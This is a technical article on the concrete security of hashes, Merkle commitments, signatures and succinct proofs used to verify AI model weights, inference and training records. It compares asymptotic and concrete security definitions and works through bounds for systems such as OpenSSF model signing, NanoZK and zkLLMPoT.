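# Concrete security of cryptographic verification for AI models and compute records

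## What digests, signatures and proofs can show about a model or a compute record

Cryptographic verification of AI systems uses hash functions, digital signatures and related tools to check claims about a model or the computing that produced it. A developer may claim that a downloaded file holds exactly the weights it released (the numbers that make up the model and are adjusted in training), that a particular answer came from a particular model, or that the log of a training run is true. The checker usually did not watch the work happen and is often not allowed to see the weights. These tools let the checker compare short strings of bits instead, and cryptographers argue that cheating would take more computation than any attacker has. Concrete security quantifies how much computation an attacker would need for a given chance of success, at the sizes people actually use.

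### Hash functions and who attacks them

A hash function turns an input of any practical length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) digest whether the input is a one-line configuration file or two terabytes of weights. The function has no secret part, so anyone can compute it. Flipping one bit of the input changes about half of the output bits, so comparing digests shows whether two files are identical but not whether they are similar.

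There are more possible files than digests, so different files with the same digest must exist, and security depends on how hard they are to find. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved hash function should have. The properties differ in how much of the problem the attacker can choose.

Second-preimage resistance means that, given a fixed input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest. An outsider who wants to swap a downloaded model has to break this property. Suppose a laboratory publishes weights W and their digest H(W), and an attacker who controls a download mirror wants users to load a tampered file W′. Users compute H(W′) and compare it with the published value. The attacker did not choose W, so to pass the check they must find a W′ that differs from W but has the same digest. Blind search takes about 2^256 attempts. NIST's *Recommendation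 for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) defines a strength of N bits to mean that a break takes 2^N operations, so this would be 256 bits of security.

SHA-256's second-preimage strength is somewhat lower for long files. The function reads its input in blocks of 512 bits, each of which updates a running 256-bit state, and an attacker can try to match any of these states. NIST therefore gives the strength as 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks. A two-terabyte file has about 3.1 × 10^10 blocks, so L is about 35 and the strength is about 221 bits, which is still far beyond any practical attack.

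Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. The attacker can choose both inputs, as can a developer who writes its own records. Without collision resistance, the developer could prepare two versions of a training log that share a digest, give the digest to a regulator, show an auditor the clean version and keep the other as the true record.

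An attacker who computes q digests has q(q − 1)/2 pairs to compare, and each pair matches with probability 2^−n if the digest has n bits. The expected number of matches is about q²/2^(n+1), which reaches one half when q is 2^(n/2). At that point the chance of at least one match is about 39 percent. This is called the birthday estimate, after the puzzle in which 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday. For SHA-256 it gives 2^128 trials, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which is still an enormous amount of work but only the square root of the number of possible digests, 2^256.

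A search for collisions can be limited to files that an auditor would accept as weights, because model files contain many bits that hardly affect the model's behaviour. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with a trillion parameters has a trillion such bits, the last bit of each parameter. Choosing whether to flip each of just 128 of them produces 2^128 variants of an honest model, and the same method produces 2^128 variants of a dishonest one. With so many pairs, an honest variant and a dishonest one are likely to share a digest.

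The digest length needed therefore depends on which attack is possible. Dang describes how an application may keep only the leftmost 96 bits of a SHA-256 digest. Finding a collision then takes about 2^48 trials, or 2.8 × 10^14, which ordinary hardware can manage. Finding a second preimage still takes about 2^96, which is 280 trillion times as many. The 96-bit digest therefore gives a downloader some protection, but it gives a regulator almost none against the developer who supplied it, because the developer could have prepared two files with the same digest.

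Preimage resistance is how hard it is for an attacker who has only a digest to find an input that produces it. This matters when the file stays secret, for example when a laboratory publishes the digest of an unreleased model or a confidential log. NIST puts the preimage resistance of SHA-256 at 256 bits for a randomly chosen digest.

*Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, by Rogaway and Shrimpton, treats a hash function as a family from which a key selects a member, and sorts security definitions by whether the key and the attacker's target are random or fixed. This gives three versions each of preimage and second-preimage resistance, but only one of collision resistance, because an attacker on a single fixed function could have a collision written into its program. Rogaway and Shrimpton prove that collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance, as textbooks often state, for two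 of the three versions. They refute it for the third, in which the function is fixed in advance, as SHA-256 is in real software. Their counterexample is a family in which one particular key sends every input to zero. The family is still collision resistant because a random key almost never selects that member, but anyone who uses that member has no second-preimage resistance. Nobody suspects that SHA-256 is such a member, but the proof does not rule it out.

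### Commitments, Merkle trees, signatures and succinct proofs

A commitment is a short value that binds its maker to data which the maker can reveal later. In the simplest version, the maker draws a random string r, publishes c = H(r, m) for the data m, and later reveals r and m so that anyone can recompute c. To open c to different data, the maker would need a collision in H. The random string keeps m hidden until then; without it, anyone who guessed m could confirm the guess by hashing it. A compute record is a log of what ran on which chips, with digests of the data, weights and settings. A developer might send a regulator a commitment to each day's entries every night. The developer could not then change those entries, but they could have been false when first written.

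A Merkle tree extends this to many pieces of data. The maker hashes each piece to get the leaves, joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains. To open one piece, the maker reveals it along with the neighbouring digest at each level on the way up. The verifier hashes the piece, combines the result with the first neighbouring digest and hashes again, repeats this for each level, and compares the final digest with the root. If a cheat opens the same position to two different pieces, the two paths start from different inputs and end in the same root, so at some level two different inputs must have produced the same digest, which is a collision. The tree is therefore as binding as the hash function is collision resistant. Implementers should mark leaves and inner nodes differently before hashing, or a cheat could pass off a pair of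 inner digests as a piece of data.

A checkpoint of one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Splitting it into one-megabyte pieces gives about two million leaves. That is just under 2^21, so the tree has depth 21, and an opening consists of 21 digests of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes, sent with the piece being checked. The verifier computes 22 hashes and doesn't need the rest of the checkpoint. Whoever provides the openings can store the whole tree, about four million digests, in about 128 megabytes. With one-kilobyte pieces there are two billion leaves, but the depth rises only to 31 and the opening to 992 bytes.

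A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret. The signer uses a private key to produce signatures and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. Without the private key, nobody should be able to produce a valid signature on a new message. Signers normally hash the data first and sign only the digest. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes this procedure in Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, using the ECDSA signature algorithm as its example. If an outside contributor prepares two files with the same digest (a collision) and persuades a publisher to sign the harmless one, the signature is also valid for the harmful one. Dang therefore rates a hash function for use in signatures by its collision strength, which is 128 bits for SHA-256. A hash function can be too weak for signatures but still acceptable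 for other uses. NIST disallowed the older SHA-1 for signatures at the end of 2013 because of attacks on its collision resistance, while Dang still accepted it for keyed checksums, which rely on preimage resistance.

Digests and signatures apply to stored bytes. To check a computation, a verifier can repeat it or ask for a succinct proof, a short string that takes much less computation to check than the original run. For example, a prover might claim that the weights under Merkle root R, applied to prompt x, give output y. In a common design, the prover writes out every intermediate value of the run as a table, with equations that the entries satisfy only if each step is correct. It then encodes the table with an error-correcting code, which spreads the effect of even one wrong entry over a large share of the positions, and commits to the result with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks random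 positions, the prover opens them, and the verifier tests the equations there. A false claim can pass one test by chance, and the probability that it passes all of them is called the soundness error. If each independent test had a 50% chance of missing a false claim, 100 tests would reduce the soundness error to 2^−100. Some designs also keep the weights secret from the verifier. In practice, a hash function usually replaces the verifier's random choices, so the proof can be a single file that anyone can check later.

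### A system in use: OpenSSF Model Signing

Digests and signatures already protect models that people download. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the format. Sigstore maintains the reference tool, a Python package called model-signing.

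1. The publisher's tool goes through the model's directory and hashes each file in it: weights, configuration, the tokenizer that cuts text into units, and so on. It can also hash large files in shards, of 1 gigabyte each by default.
2. The tool writes the file paths and digests into a list, the manifest. For the layout it uses a general format for statements about software, which in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines.
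3. The publisher signs the manifest as a whole. It can use a bare key, a certificate, a hardware device that holds the key, or a "keyless" method that Sigstore runs.
4. The tool saves the manifest, the signature and whatever a checker needs (a public key or certificates, for instance) in one separate file. Because the signature is detached in this way, the model's own files stay as they were.
5. The user's tool checks the signature against the key or identity that the user names, hashes the downloaded files again, and compares the results with the manifest.

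The two-terabyte checkpoint would make 2,000 shards, with 64 kilobytes of digests. The manifest is a flat list rather than a tree, which is simpler and adds little overhead at this size. In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a user signs a language model from IBM, deletes its configuration file, runs the check again and gets a signature mismatch. Red Hat explains that the format uses one signature for all the files because an attacker could otherwise combine separately signed files from different versions into a model that nobody released.

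The keyless method spares developers from looking after keys, which most of them do badly. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes it, the signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and the certificate in a public, append-only log. The log is a Merkle tree, and the user's tool checks an opening to confirm that the entry is there. Google (2025), which recommends this method as the default for models, adds that a public log prevents a publisher from quietly giving different users different versions. If somebody at the company reads the log, they can also spot an insider who signs a rogue model in the company's name.

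In April 2025, when version 1.0 of the tool came out, Red Hat listed SHA-256 and BLAKE2 as the supported hash functions. Version 1.1.0 added BLAKE3, a faster relative of BLAKE2, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. As of May 2026 the latest version was Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released on 10 October 2025, and its package page still listed the software as alpha. According to the release notes, until version 1.0.1 the command-line tool could find that a signature was invalid but still report that verification had passed and return an exit code indicating success. Analysing the hash functions would not have caught this fault. Version 1.1.0 also added an option to ignore files that are missing from the manifest, and a successful check with that option covers only the files in the manifest.

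NVIDIA, the best-known adopter of model signing, has signed all of its own models in the NGC Catalog, its model hub, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* dates the adoption to July 2025. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the company's certificate from the catalog's own server, so a user who downloads it anew each time trusts that server for both the key and the model. Red Hat has also added model signing to its signing product, according to its *Release Notes*. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how model files reach the servers that run them, finds that publishers sign models but that enforcement on the download path is still manual.

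A successful signature check shows that the holder of a certain key or account signed these exact bytes. Believing the signer's claims about those bytes is a separate decision, which the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves to the user's own policy. A signature on a model file also does not cover what the model later does. Sharif notes, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that Sigstore signs models at rest and does not cover their outputs or the origin of their training data.

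Often the signed file is not the one that runs. Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, usually made by a third party, which stores each weight in about four bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such copies on the model hub Hugging Face. None of the 198 usable repositories recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the copy bit for bit, partly because the file format has no field for the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. But for four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details and rebuilt seven of eight target files exactly on ordinary PC processors. One of the details was whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which changes the rounding. A difference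 of that size barely affects the model, but it gives an entirely different digest. The maker of the copy could sign it, and the signature would be valid, but it would not connect the copy to the weights that the original developer signed.

### Three meanings of "secure"

Each of these tools depends on some task being infeasible, and cryptographers call a tool "secure" in different senses. A scheme is asymptotically secure if every polynomial-time attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as a size parameter, such as the digest length, grows. This describes what happens as the size grows without bound, but SHA-256 has a fixed digest length. Concrete security gives numbers for a particular size. Preneel (2010), in *Cryptographic Hash Functions*, defines collision resistance to mean that any algorithm running for at most time t finds a collision with probability below ε.

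Engineers mostly call a function secure when capable people have tried for years to break it and failed. The official strengths of SHA-256 rest on this kind of evidence. No theorem proves that its collision strength is 128 bits. Dang calls this the "expected" strength, reports that it is "currently believed to be true", and adds that in 2012 nobody knew of a shortcut for finding preimages.

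## Security as a limit: the asymptotic definition

Before 1982, people trusted a cryptographic scheme only because clever people had failed to break it. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, credits the change mainly to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. They defined what an encryption scheme should achieve, built a scheme, and proved that it meets the definition if a certain problem in number theory is hard. Their definition, like all the early ones in the field, is asymptotic.

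### The definition

An asymptotic definition applies to a family of schemes, one for each value of a size parameter n, such as the bit length of a key or digest. Many papers call n the security parameter and write it as λ.

The definition considers only attackers that run in polynomial time. An attacker is a single algorithm that works at every size n and may make random choices. It runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed numbers C and d, it never takes more than C·n^d steps. Doubling n makes an attack of n^3 steps eight times as long. An attack of 2^n steps is not polynomial, because 2^n eventually exceeds C·n^d, whatever the fixed values of C and d.

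A scheme is asymptotically secure if every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible advantage, where advantage is the attacker's chance of winning beyond what guessing gives. A function ε(n) is negligible if, for every c > 0, there is a threshold N such that ε(n) < n^−c for all n ≥ N. In other words, ε(n) must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n^2, 1/n^100 and so on, and stay there. The function 2^−n does this, but 1/n^10 does not, since it never falls below 1/n^11.

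In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) measured attackers by circuit size instead. They required the size of the smallest circuit that beats guessing by one over a polynomial in n to grow faster than any polynomial in n. Each circuit takes inputs of only one size, so this definition also covers attackers that use a different design for each n.

### The game for a family of hash functions

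In the collision resistance game, the attacker plays against a referee called the challenger. Let H be a family of hash functions in which each key K selects one function, H_K.

1. The challenger draws a key K at random from the keys of size n and gives it to the attacker. The key is not secret.
2. The attacker computes for as long as its polynomial time limit allows and then outputs two inputs, x1 and x2.
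3. The attacker wins if x1 and x2 are different and H_K(x1) = H_K(x2).

The advantage is the probability of winning, over the random key and the attacker's random choices. The family is collision resistant if this probability is negligible for every polynomial-time attacker. O'Neill, in the lecture slides *Hash Functions*, sets out this game and gives a family that fails it: H_K(x) is the remainder when x is divided by K, where K can be any number up to 2^256. The attacker outputs 0 and K, which both hash to 0, and wins every time. This attack works even though the digests can be as long as those of SHA-256.

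In the version above, the attacker sees the function before choosing either input. *On the Design of Provably-Secure Cryptographic Hash Functions* credits this version to Ivan Damgård. Naor and Yung's version is weaker because the attacker must name one input before the challenger draws the key. A developer who hashes training logs with SHA-256 knows the function before writing the logs, so a regulator needs Damgård's stronger condition.

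### The case for the definition

A designer cannot list every attack in advance, because the attacker acts after the design is finished and looks for what the designer did not expect. Goldreich (2006) concludes in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that designers can justify assumptions about an attacker's computing power, but not about the attacker's strategy. The asymptotic definition follows this rule by covering every polynomial-time algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet.

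The definition also does not depend on the machine or the year. A chip a thousand times faster changes the constant C but not the exponent d, so an attack that was not polynomial on a 1984 computer is not polynomial on a 2026 computer. Ordinary computers of different designs can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Quantum computers are the likely exception, because a large one could factor numbers in polynomial time, which would break Goldwasser and Micali's scheme.

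Asymptotic results are also easy to combine. Suppose a developer makes n^3 commitments over the life of a compute record, and an attacker has a negligible chance ε(n) of cheating on each. The chance of cheating on at least one is then at most n^3·ε(n). This is still negligible, because ε(n) eventually falls below n^−(c+3) for every c.

Proofs combine in the same way. Damgård proved that a collision-resistant function for short inputs of fixed length can be used to build one for inputs of any length. A second proof derives the security of Merkle trees from that function, and a third derives the security of a protocol from the tree it uses. Each proof is a reduction, an explicit procedure that turns an attack on the larger system into an attack on its component. According to *Security Models Notes* (Villar, 2025), a reduction must turn a polynomial-time attacker into another polynomial-time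 attacker, and a non-negligible advantage into another non-negligible advantage. If every reduction in a chain meets both conditions, so does the whole chain.

Some of these chains support surprising results. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else, so a laboratory could use one to prove something about its weights while keeping them secret. Goldreich recalls that researchers wondered whether any hard problem had such proofs. A reduction then showed that some do if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Twenty years later, he still knew of no other argument for believing that hard problems have zero-knowledge proofs.

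The definition is perhaps most useful for exposing designs that fail at every size. Goldwasser and Micali criticised the public-key encryption of their day on these grounds. For a suitable large prime p and base g, nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from g^x mod p. But the last bit of x is easy to find, because x is even exactly when g^x is a square modulo p, which can be tested quickly. If a sender hid a one-bit message in the last bit of x, an eavesdropper could read it no matter how long the prime was.

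O'Neill gives a similar example for hashing, built from a block cipher E (a keyed, reversible scrambling function such as AES). The hash of two blocks a and b is E_K(E_K(a) ⊕ b), where ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The attacker knows K, so it can run the cipher backwards. It picks a, b and a different second block b′, then solves for the first block a′ that makes E_K(a′) ⊕ b′ equal to E_K(a) ⊕ b, which gives both pairs the same hash. This takes one encryption and one decryption, and a stronger cipher or a longer block would not help. We can therefore see that the design is unsound without deciding how many operations are too many for an attacker.

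The asymptotic definition classifies a scheme as either secure or not, and that classification can also stay the same when the definition is written differently. Goldwasser and Micali proposed two definitions of secure public-key encryption, and Andrew Yao proposed a third that looks very different. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, proved the three equivalent. Rogaway, who prefers concrete security, acknowledges that the concrete approach only measures an attacker's advantage and leaves users to decide how much is acceptable.

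### What the limit leaves out

The definition of negligible requires a threshold N for each c but does not limit how large N may be. An attack that succeeds with probability 2^−√n has a negligible chance of success, because 2^−√n is smaller than n^−c whenever √n is larger than c·log2(n), and a square root eventually outgrows any multiple of a logarithm. But the threshold N is 256 for c = 2 and about 20,500 for c = 10. At n = 128, √n is about 11.3 and the attack succeeds about once in 2,500 attempts. Reducing its success probability to 2^−128 requires n = 16,384.

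The same problem affects running times. If the best attack takes 2^(n/4) steps, no polynomial-time attacker can carry it out as n grows, so the scheme can be asymptotically secure. At n = 128 the attack takes 2^32 steps, or about 4.3 billion, which a laptop can finish in seconds or minutes if the steps are simple. The table compares four possible running times for the best attack on a scheme.

| Steps in the best attack | Asymptotic verdict | n = 128 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 |
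|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(n/2) | secure | 2^64 | 2^128 | 2^512 |
| 2^(n/4) | secure | 2^32 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 2^√n | secure | about 2^11 | 2^16 | 2^32 |
| n^20 | broken | 2^140 | 2^160 | 2^200 |

An attack of n^20 steps is polynomial, so the scheme is broken under this definition, even though nobody could run the attack at any of these sizes. A laptop could run the 2^√n attack at all three sizes, yet the scheme it breaks counts as secure. The n^20 attack takes fewer steps than the 2^√n attack only once n exceeds about 113,000.

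Reductions can involve similar losses, which an asymptotic theorem need not include. For example, a reduction that divides the attacker's chance of success by n^3 meets Villar's conditions, but at n = 128 that means dividing it by about two million.

Goldreich accepts this point. He calls polynomial time a "very convenient convention" that is inessential to the theory, and says explicit bounds would be more accurate but much more cumbersome. He also regrets that many people ignore the overhead of a reduction, and warns against turning the convention into a fetish. Rogaway thinks the convention did more damage. He says asymptotic language put off people who built real systems and encouraged a less relevant style of theory, and that for years theorists and practitioners went to separate conferences.

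SHA-256 presents a more basic difficulty because it has no n that can grow. The longest output in the SHA-2 family is 512 bits. SHA-256 also has no key for a challenger to draw, so O'Neill classes it as keyless. Its internal constants would not serve as such a key, because they come from the square and cube roots of small primes rather than a random draw, and there is no rule for producing longer ones.

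Under the asymptotic definition, SHA-256 would count as broken because of a search that nobody could ever finish. Hashing 2^256 + 1 different inputs is certain to produce a collision. That number does not depend on the security parameter n, so the search takes a constant number of steps, which counts as polynomial time. Rogaway makes a related point about block ciphers, which rarely have a natural security parameter either.

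### From a theorem about λ to a system that uses SHA-256

Research on verifiable AI often has to deal with this gap. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lightweight way for a client to check that a cloud server ran the model it promised. The client holds a Merkle root of the correct weights. The server answers a query and commits to all the intermediate values of the run with a second root. The client then picks a random path through the network from an output back to the input, and the server opens the weights and values needed to check it. At each point on the path, the client recomputes the value from those that feed into it.

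Anchuri and colleagues state their security claims asymptotically. For parameters generated for size λ, they require that any efficient attacker has probability at most negl(λ) of finding two different models with the same commitment, where negl(λ) denotes some negligible function. They also define an idealised path test in which the client can read any weight or committed value directly. If this test accepts a wrong answer with probability at most ε(λ), they prove that the full protocol's error is at most ε(λ) + negl(λ).

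The speed test ran the protocol on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, and built the Merkle tree with SHA-256. Committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds. The theorem assumes a commitment scheme with a version for every λ, but the tested system used SHA-256, which is the same function whatever λ is. The theorem therefore gives no value of negl(λ) for that system, and a reader cannot set λ to 128 and conclude that the error is 2^−128.

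The theorem's proof is still useful at a single size. Rogaway observes that an asymptotic proof contains a concrete one, which a reader with some experience can extract. Here, the concrete proof is the usual argument that a Merkle tree is binding. If two different models have the same root in trees of the same shape, those trees contain a SHA-256 collision. Finding it takes little more computation than hashing both models, so swapping models under one root is about as hard as finding a collision in SHA-256. The usual estimate of that difficulty, 2^128 operations, comes from the study of attacks and not from the theorem.

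The negl(λ) term also covers only the commitments. The path test has a separate error, ε, which a longer digest would not reduce. The test formally takes λ as an input, but none of its steps uses it. The error ε can be large when the server can forge values freely, since a server that alters one value in a layer of N values escapes detection by a single random path with probability at least 1 − 1/N.

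Anchuri and colleagues also use the word "negligible" in its everyday sense. Their test never failed to tell apart models that behaved very differently, and they infer that the probability of failure is negligible. No experiment on a fixed set of models can show this in the defined sense, because the definition concerns how the probability changes as λ grows. Their experiment with two image classifiers covered 176,100 paths without a miss. The paths were not independent, because each image supplied 50 of them. Even if they had been, the result would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 59,000.

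## Security as a number: concrete bounds for systems in use

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway went from graduate school to IBM, hoping to bring cryptographic theory into practice. Practitioners there used DES, a block cipher with a 56-bit key and 64-bit blocks. Like SHA-256, DES comes in only one size, so it poses the same problem for the asymptotic definition. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recalls that at first they thought no proof about such a cipher was possible. They then realised that a definition of security can measure how well each attacker does, without mentioning polynomial time.

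According to Bellare's *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (1999), practitioners want concrete bounds because they need to know how many cycles of computation a scheme can withstand and how long its keys should be. Terms like "polynomial" and "negligible" describe these only loosely. Bellare thinks that leaving the numbers implicit in asymptotic proofs hides how much there is to gain from improving them.

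### The concrete definition

The concrete definition uses the same games as the asymptotic one but does not take a limit. For a given scheme, let Adv(t, q) be the largest advantage that any attacker can achieve in at most t steps and with at most q queries. In each query, the attacker chooses an input and sees the scheme's output on it. A concrete theorem bounds Adv(t, q) by an explicit formula.

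Bellare, Rogaway and Joe Kilian applied this to CBC-MAC, a standard way to compute a tag showing that a message is genuine. The sender and the receiver share a secret key. The sender splits the message into blocks, encrypts the first, combines the result with the second block using ⊕, encrypts again, and so on through the last block. The final output is the tag. An auditor could use such tags to check log entries from a chip that holds the same key.

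Suppose the attacker sees the tags of q messages, each n blocks long, with l bits in a block, and then tries to forge the tag of a new message of the same length. As Bellare states the theorem, the forgery succeeds with probability at most

ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2^l.

ε is the best chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function in about the same time, given nq examples of its output. The other terms would remain even if the cipher were perfectly random. The 1/2^l term is the probability that the attacker guesses the tag. The cipher processes about nq blocks in all, and the attacker gains if two of the intermediate values coincide. The q²n² term is a birthday estimate of the chance of that happening.

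Rogaway calculates that for AES, which has 128-bit blocks, a billion one-kilobyte messages add at most 2^-55 to a forger's chance of success, beyond the insecurity of AES itself. For DES, the formula gives about 2,700 for the same messages. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. A DES user has to change keys much sooner or choose a cipher with longer blocks.

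Bellare treats an attack as an upper limit on a scheme's security and a proven bound as a lower limit. Preneel and van Oorschot found an attack on CBC-MAC that needs about 2^(l/2) messages, or 4.3 billion for DES. The formula above reaches 1 at about 19 million one-kilobyte messages. Between 19 million and 4.3 billion messages, these two results don't settle whether CBC-MAC with DES is secure. A better proof or a better attack could narrow that range.

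### Tight and loose reductions

A concrete theorem must also include the security lost in its reduction. Suppose a signature scheme relies on a mathematical problem that any attacker running for t steps solves with probability at most t/2^128. The reduction turns any algorithm that forges signatures into one that solves the problem.

In a tight reduction, the solver takes about as long as the forger and succeeds about as often. A forger that runs for 2^60 steps therefore succeeds with probability at most 2^60/2^128 = 2^-68.

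In a loose reduction, the solver might have to embed its problem in one of 2^40 messages, and would succeed only if the forger attacks that message. The solver's chance is then the forger's chance divided by 2^40, so the theorem allows the forger a chance of up to 2^-28, or about 1 in 270 million. To get back to 2^-68, the designer needs a problem with 168 bits of strength instead of 128. On an elliptic curve, where the strength is about half the bit length of the group, this means going from 256 bits to 336, which makes every signature slower.

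A scheme with a loose reduction may still be as strong as the underlying problem, even if nobody has proved it. But a designer who wants the proven guarantee has to use longer keys to make up for the loss, which is why Bellare and Rogaway put so much work into tight reductions. The reduction for Merkle trees is about as tight as possible. Anyone given two conflicting openings of the two-terabyte checkpoint's tree can extract a SHA-256 collision by recomputing 44 hashes.

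### Adding up small chances

Most concrete bounds for large systems use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events depend on one another. The birthday estimate, for example, adds up the chances of a match over all pairs of inputs. For an ideal 256-bit hash function, whose digests are random and independent, the chance of a collision among q inputs is therefore at most q²/2^257.

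| Trials q | Chance of a collision | In decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 2^64 | 2^-129 | 1.5 × 10^-39 |
| 2^80 | 2^-97 | 6.3 × 10^-30 |
| 2^100 | 2^-57 | 6.9 × 10^-18 |

The chance grows with the square of the work, so an attacker who does 2^16 times as many trials gets 2^32 times the chance.

SHA-256 has 128 bits of collision strength, which means that an attacker needs about 2^128 trials to have a good chance of finding a collision. The chance is 2^-128 only for an attacker who makes about 2^64.5 trials, or 2.6 × 10^19. Bitcoin miners together compute more hashes than that every second. The security analyses of two recent proof systems for language models nevertheless use 2^-128 as the chance of a collision.

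### NanoZK

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes how a provider can prove that a language model with committed weights produced a given output, without revealing the weights. The provider proves each layer separately and commits to the values passed between layers. A model with L transformer blocks has L + 2 layers here, counting the input embedding and the output head. The proofs for 12 layers total about 83 kilobytes.

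A provider who wants a wrong output accepted has to do at least one of three things at some layer:

1. It can prove a false statement about the layer. Let the chance of this be ε_IPA, after the inner-product argument that the proofs use to show facts about committed numbers without revealing them.
2. It can open the commitment between two layers to two different sets of values, with chance ε_bind. This requires solving the discrete logarithm problem (recovering the multiplier from a multiple of a point) on an elliptic curve called Pallas.
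3. It can find a collision in SHA-256, which chains the commitments together, with chance ε_H.

By the union bound, the total is at most (L + 2)(ε_IPA + ε_bind + ε_H). Wang sets each of the three terms to 2^-128. For 32 blocks, the bound is 3 × 34 × 2^-128 = 102 × 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-37 (roughly 2^-121). For 12 blocks, it is 42 × 2^-128, or about 1.2 × 10^-37. The paper's appendix mistakenly gives the 32-block figure of 3 × 10^-37 for the 12-block model, but the difference is negligible at this scale.

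The union bound is valid but looser than necessary. It counts the chance of a SHA-256 collision once per layer, although a single search that finds no collision protects every layer. It also counts the commitment term once per layer, although a double opening in any layer solves the same kind of problem on the same curve. Counting each of these two terms only once would reduce the total from 102 terms to 36.

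Wang's short version of the theorem writes the error terms as negl(λ) and then replaces them with 2^-λ, where λ = 128. This is the weak step, because the definition of negligible does not allow that replacement. The full version is closer to a concrete theorem because it assumes that SHA-256 is "(t, ε_H)-collision-resistant". But it sets t to poly(λ), an unspecified polynomial in λ, so it gives no numerical limit on the attacker's work.

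The usual estimates let us fill in the missing work. On a curve with about 2^255 points, the best general attack on discrete logarithms succeeds after T steps with probability around T²/2^255, again by a birthday argument. Suppose cheating in the inner-product argument is exactly as hard as solving that problem, with no loss in the reduction, and the attacker also computes T hashes. For 32 blocks, Wang's formula then gives about 2^-121 at T = 2^64, 2^-89 at T = 2^80 and 2^-49 at T = 2^100. The published figure is about right for an attacker who takes 2^64 steps, and even the 2^-89 at 2^80 steps is far too small to worry about.

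The figure has further conditions:

- Each layer's circuit, the list of equations that the proof checks, must encode the model's arithmetic correctly.
- SHA-256 must be an adequate substitute for the verifier's random challenges, including against a prover who tries many times.
- The attacker must not have a large quantum computer, which would solve the discrete logarithm problem.
- The verifier must check every layer.

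The last condition matters because Wang also offers a cheaper audit that checks only some of the layers. If the auditor picks half the layers at random after the provider has committed to everything, a provider that tampered with one layer escapes with probability one half. Ten independent such audits reduce that to about 1 in 1,000, still far above 10^-37. The 32-block figure is for a model larger than any that Wang proved end to end. The measured proofs of whole blocks stop at a width of 128, and the times for a block of GPT-2's width, 768, are projections.

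### zkLLMPoT

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a proof about the result of training. The trainer first commits to the finished weights. An auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves the committed model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. For OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, committing takes 175 seconds, proving about 59 seconds and verifying under half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of the model's operations on synthetic data.

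Their soundness theorem has three terms. The chance that the auditor accepts a false loss is at most

(sum of the errors of all arguments) + (error of the inner-product openings) + Adv_DL(t).

Adv_DL(t) is the best chance of solving a discrete logarithm in t steps.

The first term is statistical, so it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, provided the challenges are random. Most of the arguments are sumchecks. In a sumcheck, the prover claims that the values of a polynomial at 2^n points add up to a given total, and the verifier takes n rounds to reduce this to a claim about a single point. In each round the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, of degree at most μ, and the verifier tests it at a random element of a field with about 2^255 elements. Two different polynomials of degree at most μ agree at no more than μ points, so a false claim passes a round with probability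 at most μ/2^255. The longest sumcheck has 23 rounds and degree 4, which gives an error of 92/2^255, or less than 2^-248.

The other arguments show that the prover took values of functions such as the exponential from the correct public table. The largest looks up 2^23 values in a table of 2^12 entries, and its error is about 2^35/2^255 = 2^-220. OPT-1.3B needs 1,926 arguments in all. Even if every one had an error of 2^-220, their errors would add up to about 2^-209.

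The second and third terms are computational, and Liang and colleagues put each at about 2^-128. Their sum is 2^-127, which gives the reported 127 bits, and the statistical term is too small to affect that figure. They state the result conditionally, but the final figure omits the number of attacker steps, t, which the theorem includes. By the same estimate as before, Adv_DL(t) is near 2^-128 for an attacker with about 2^64 steps, 2^-95 with 2^80 steps and 2^-55 with 2^100.

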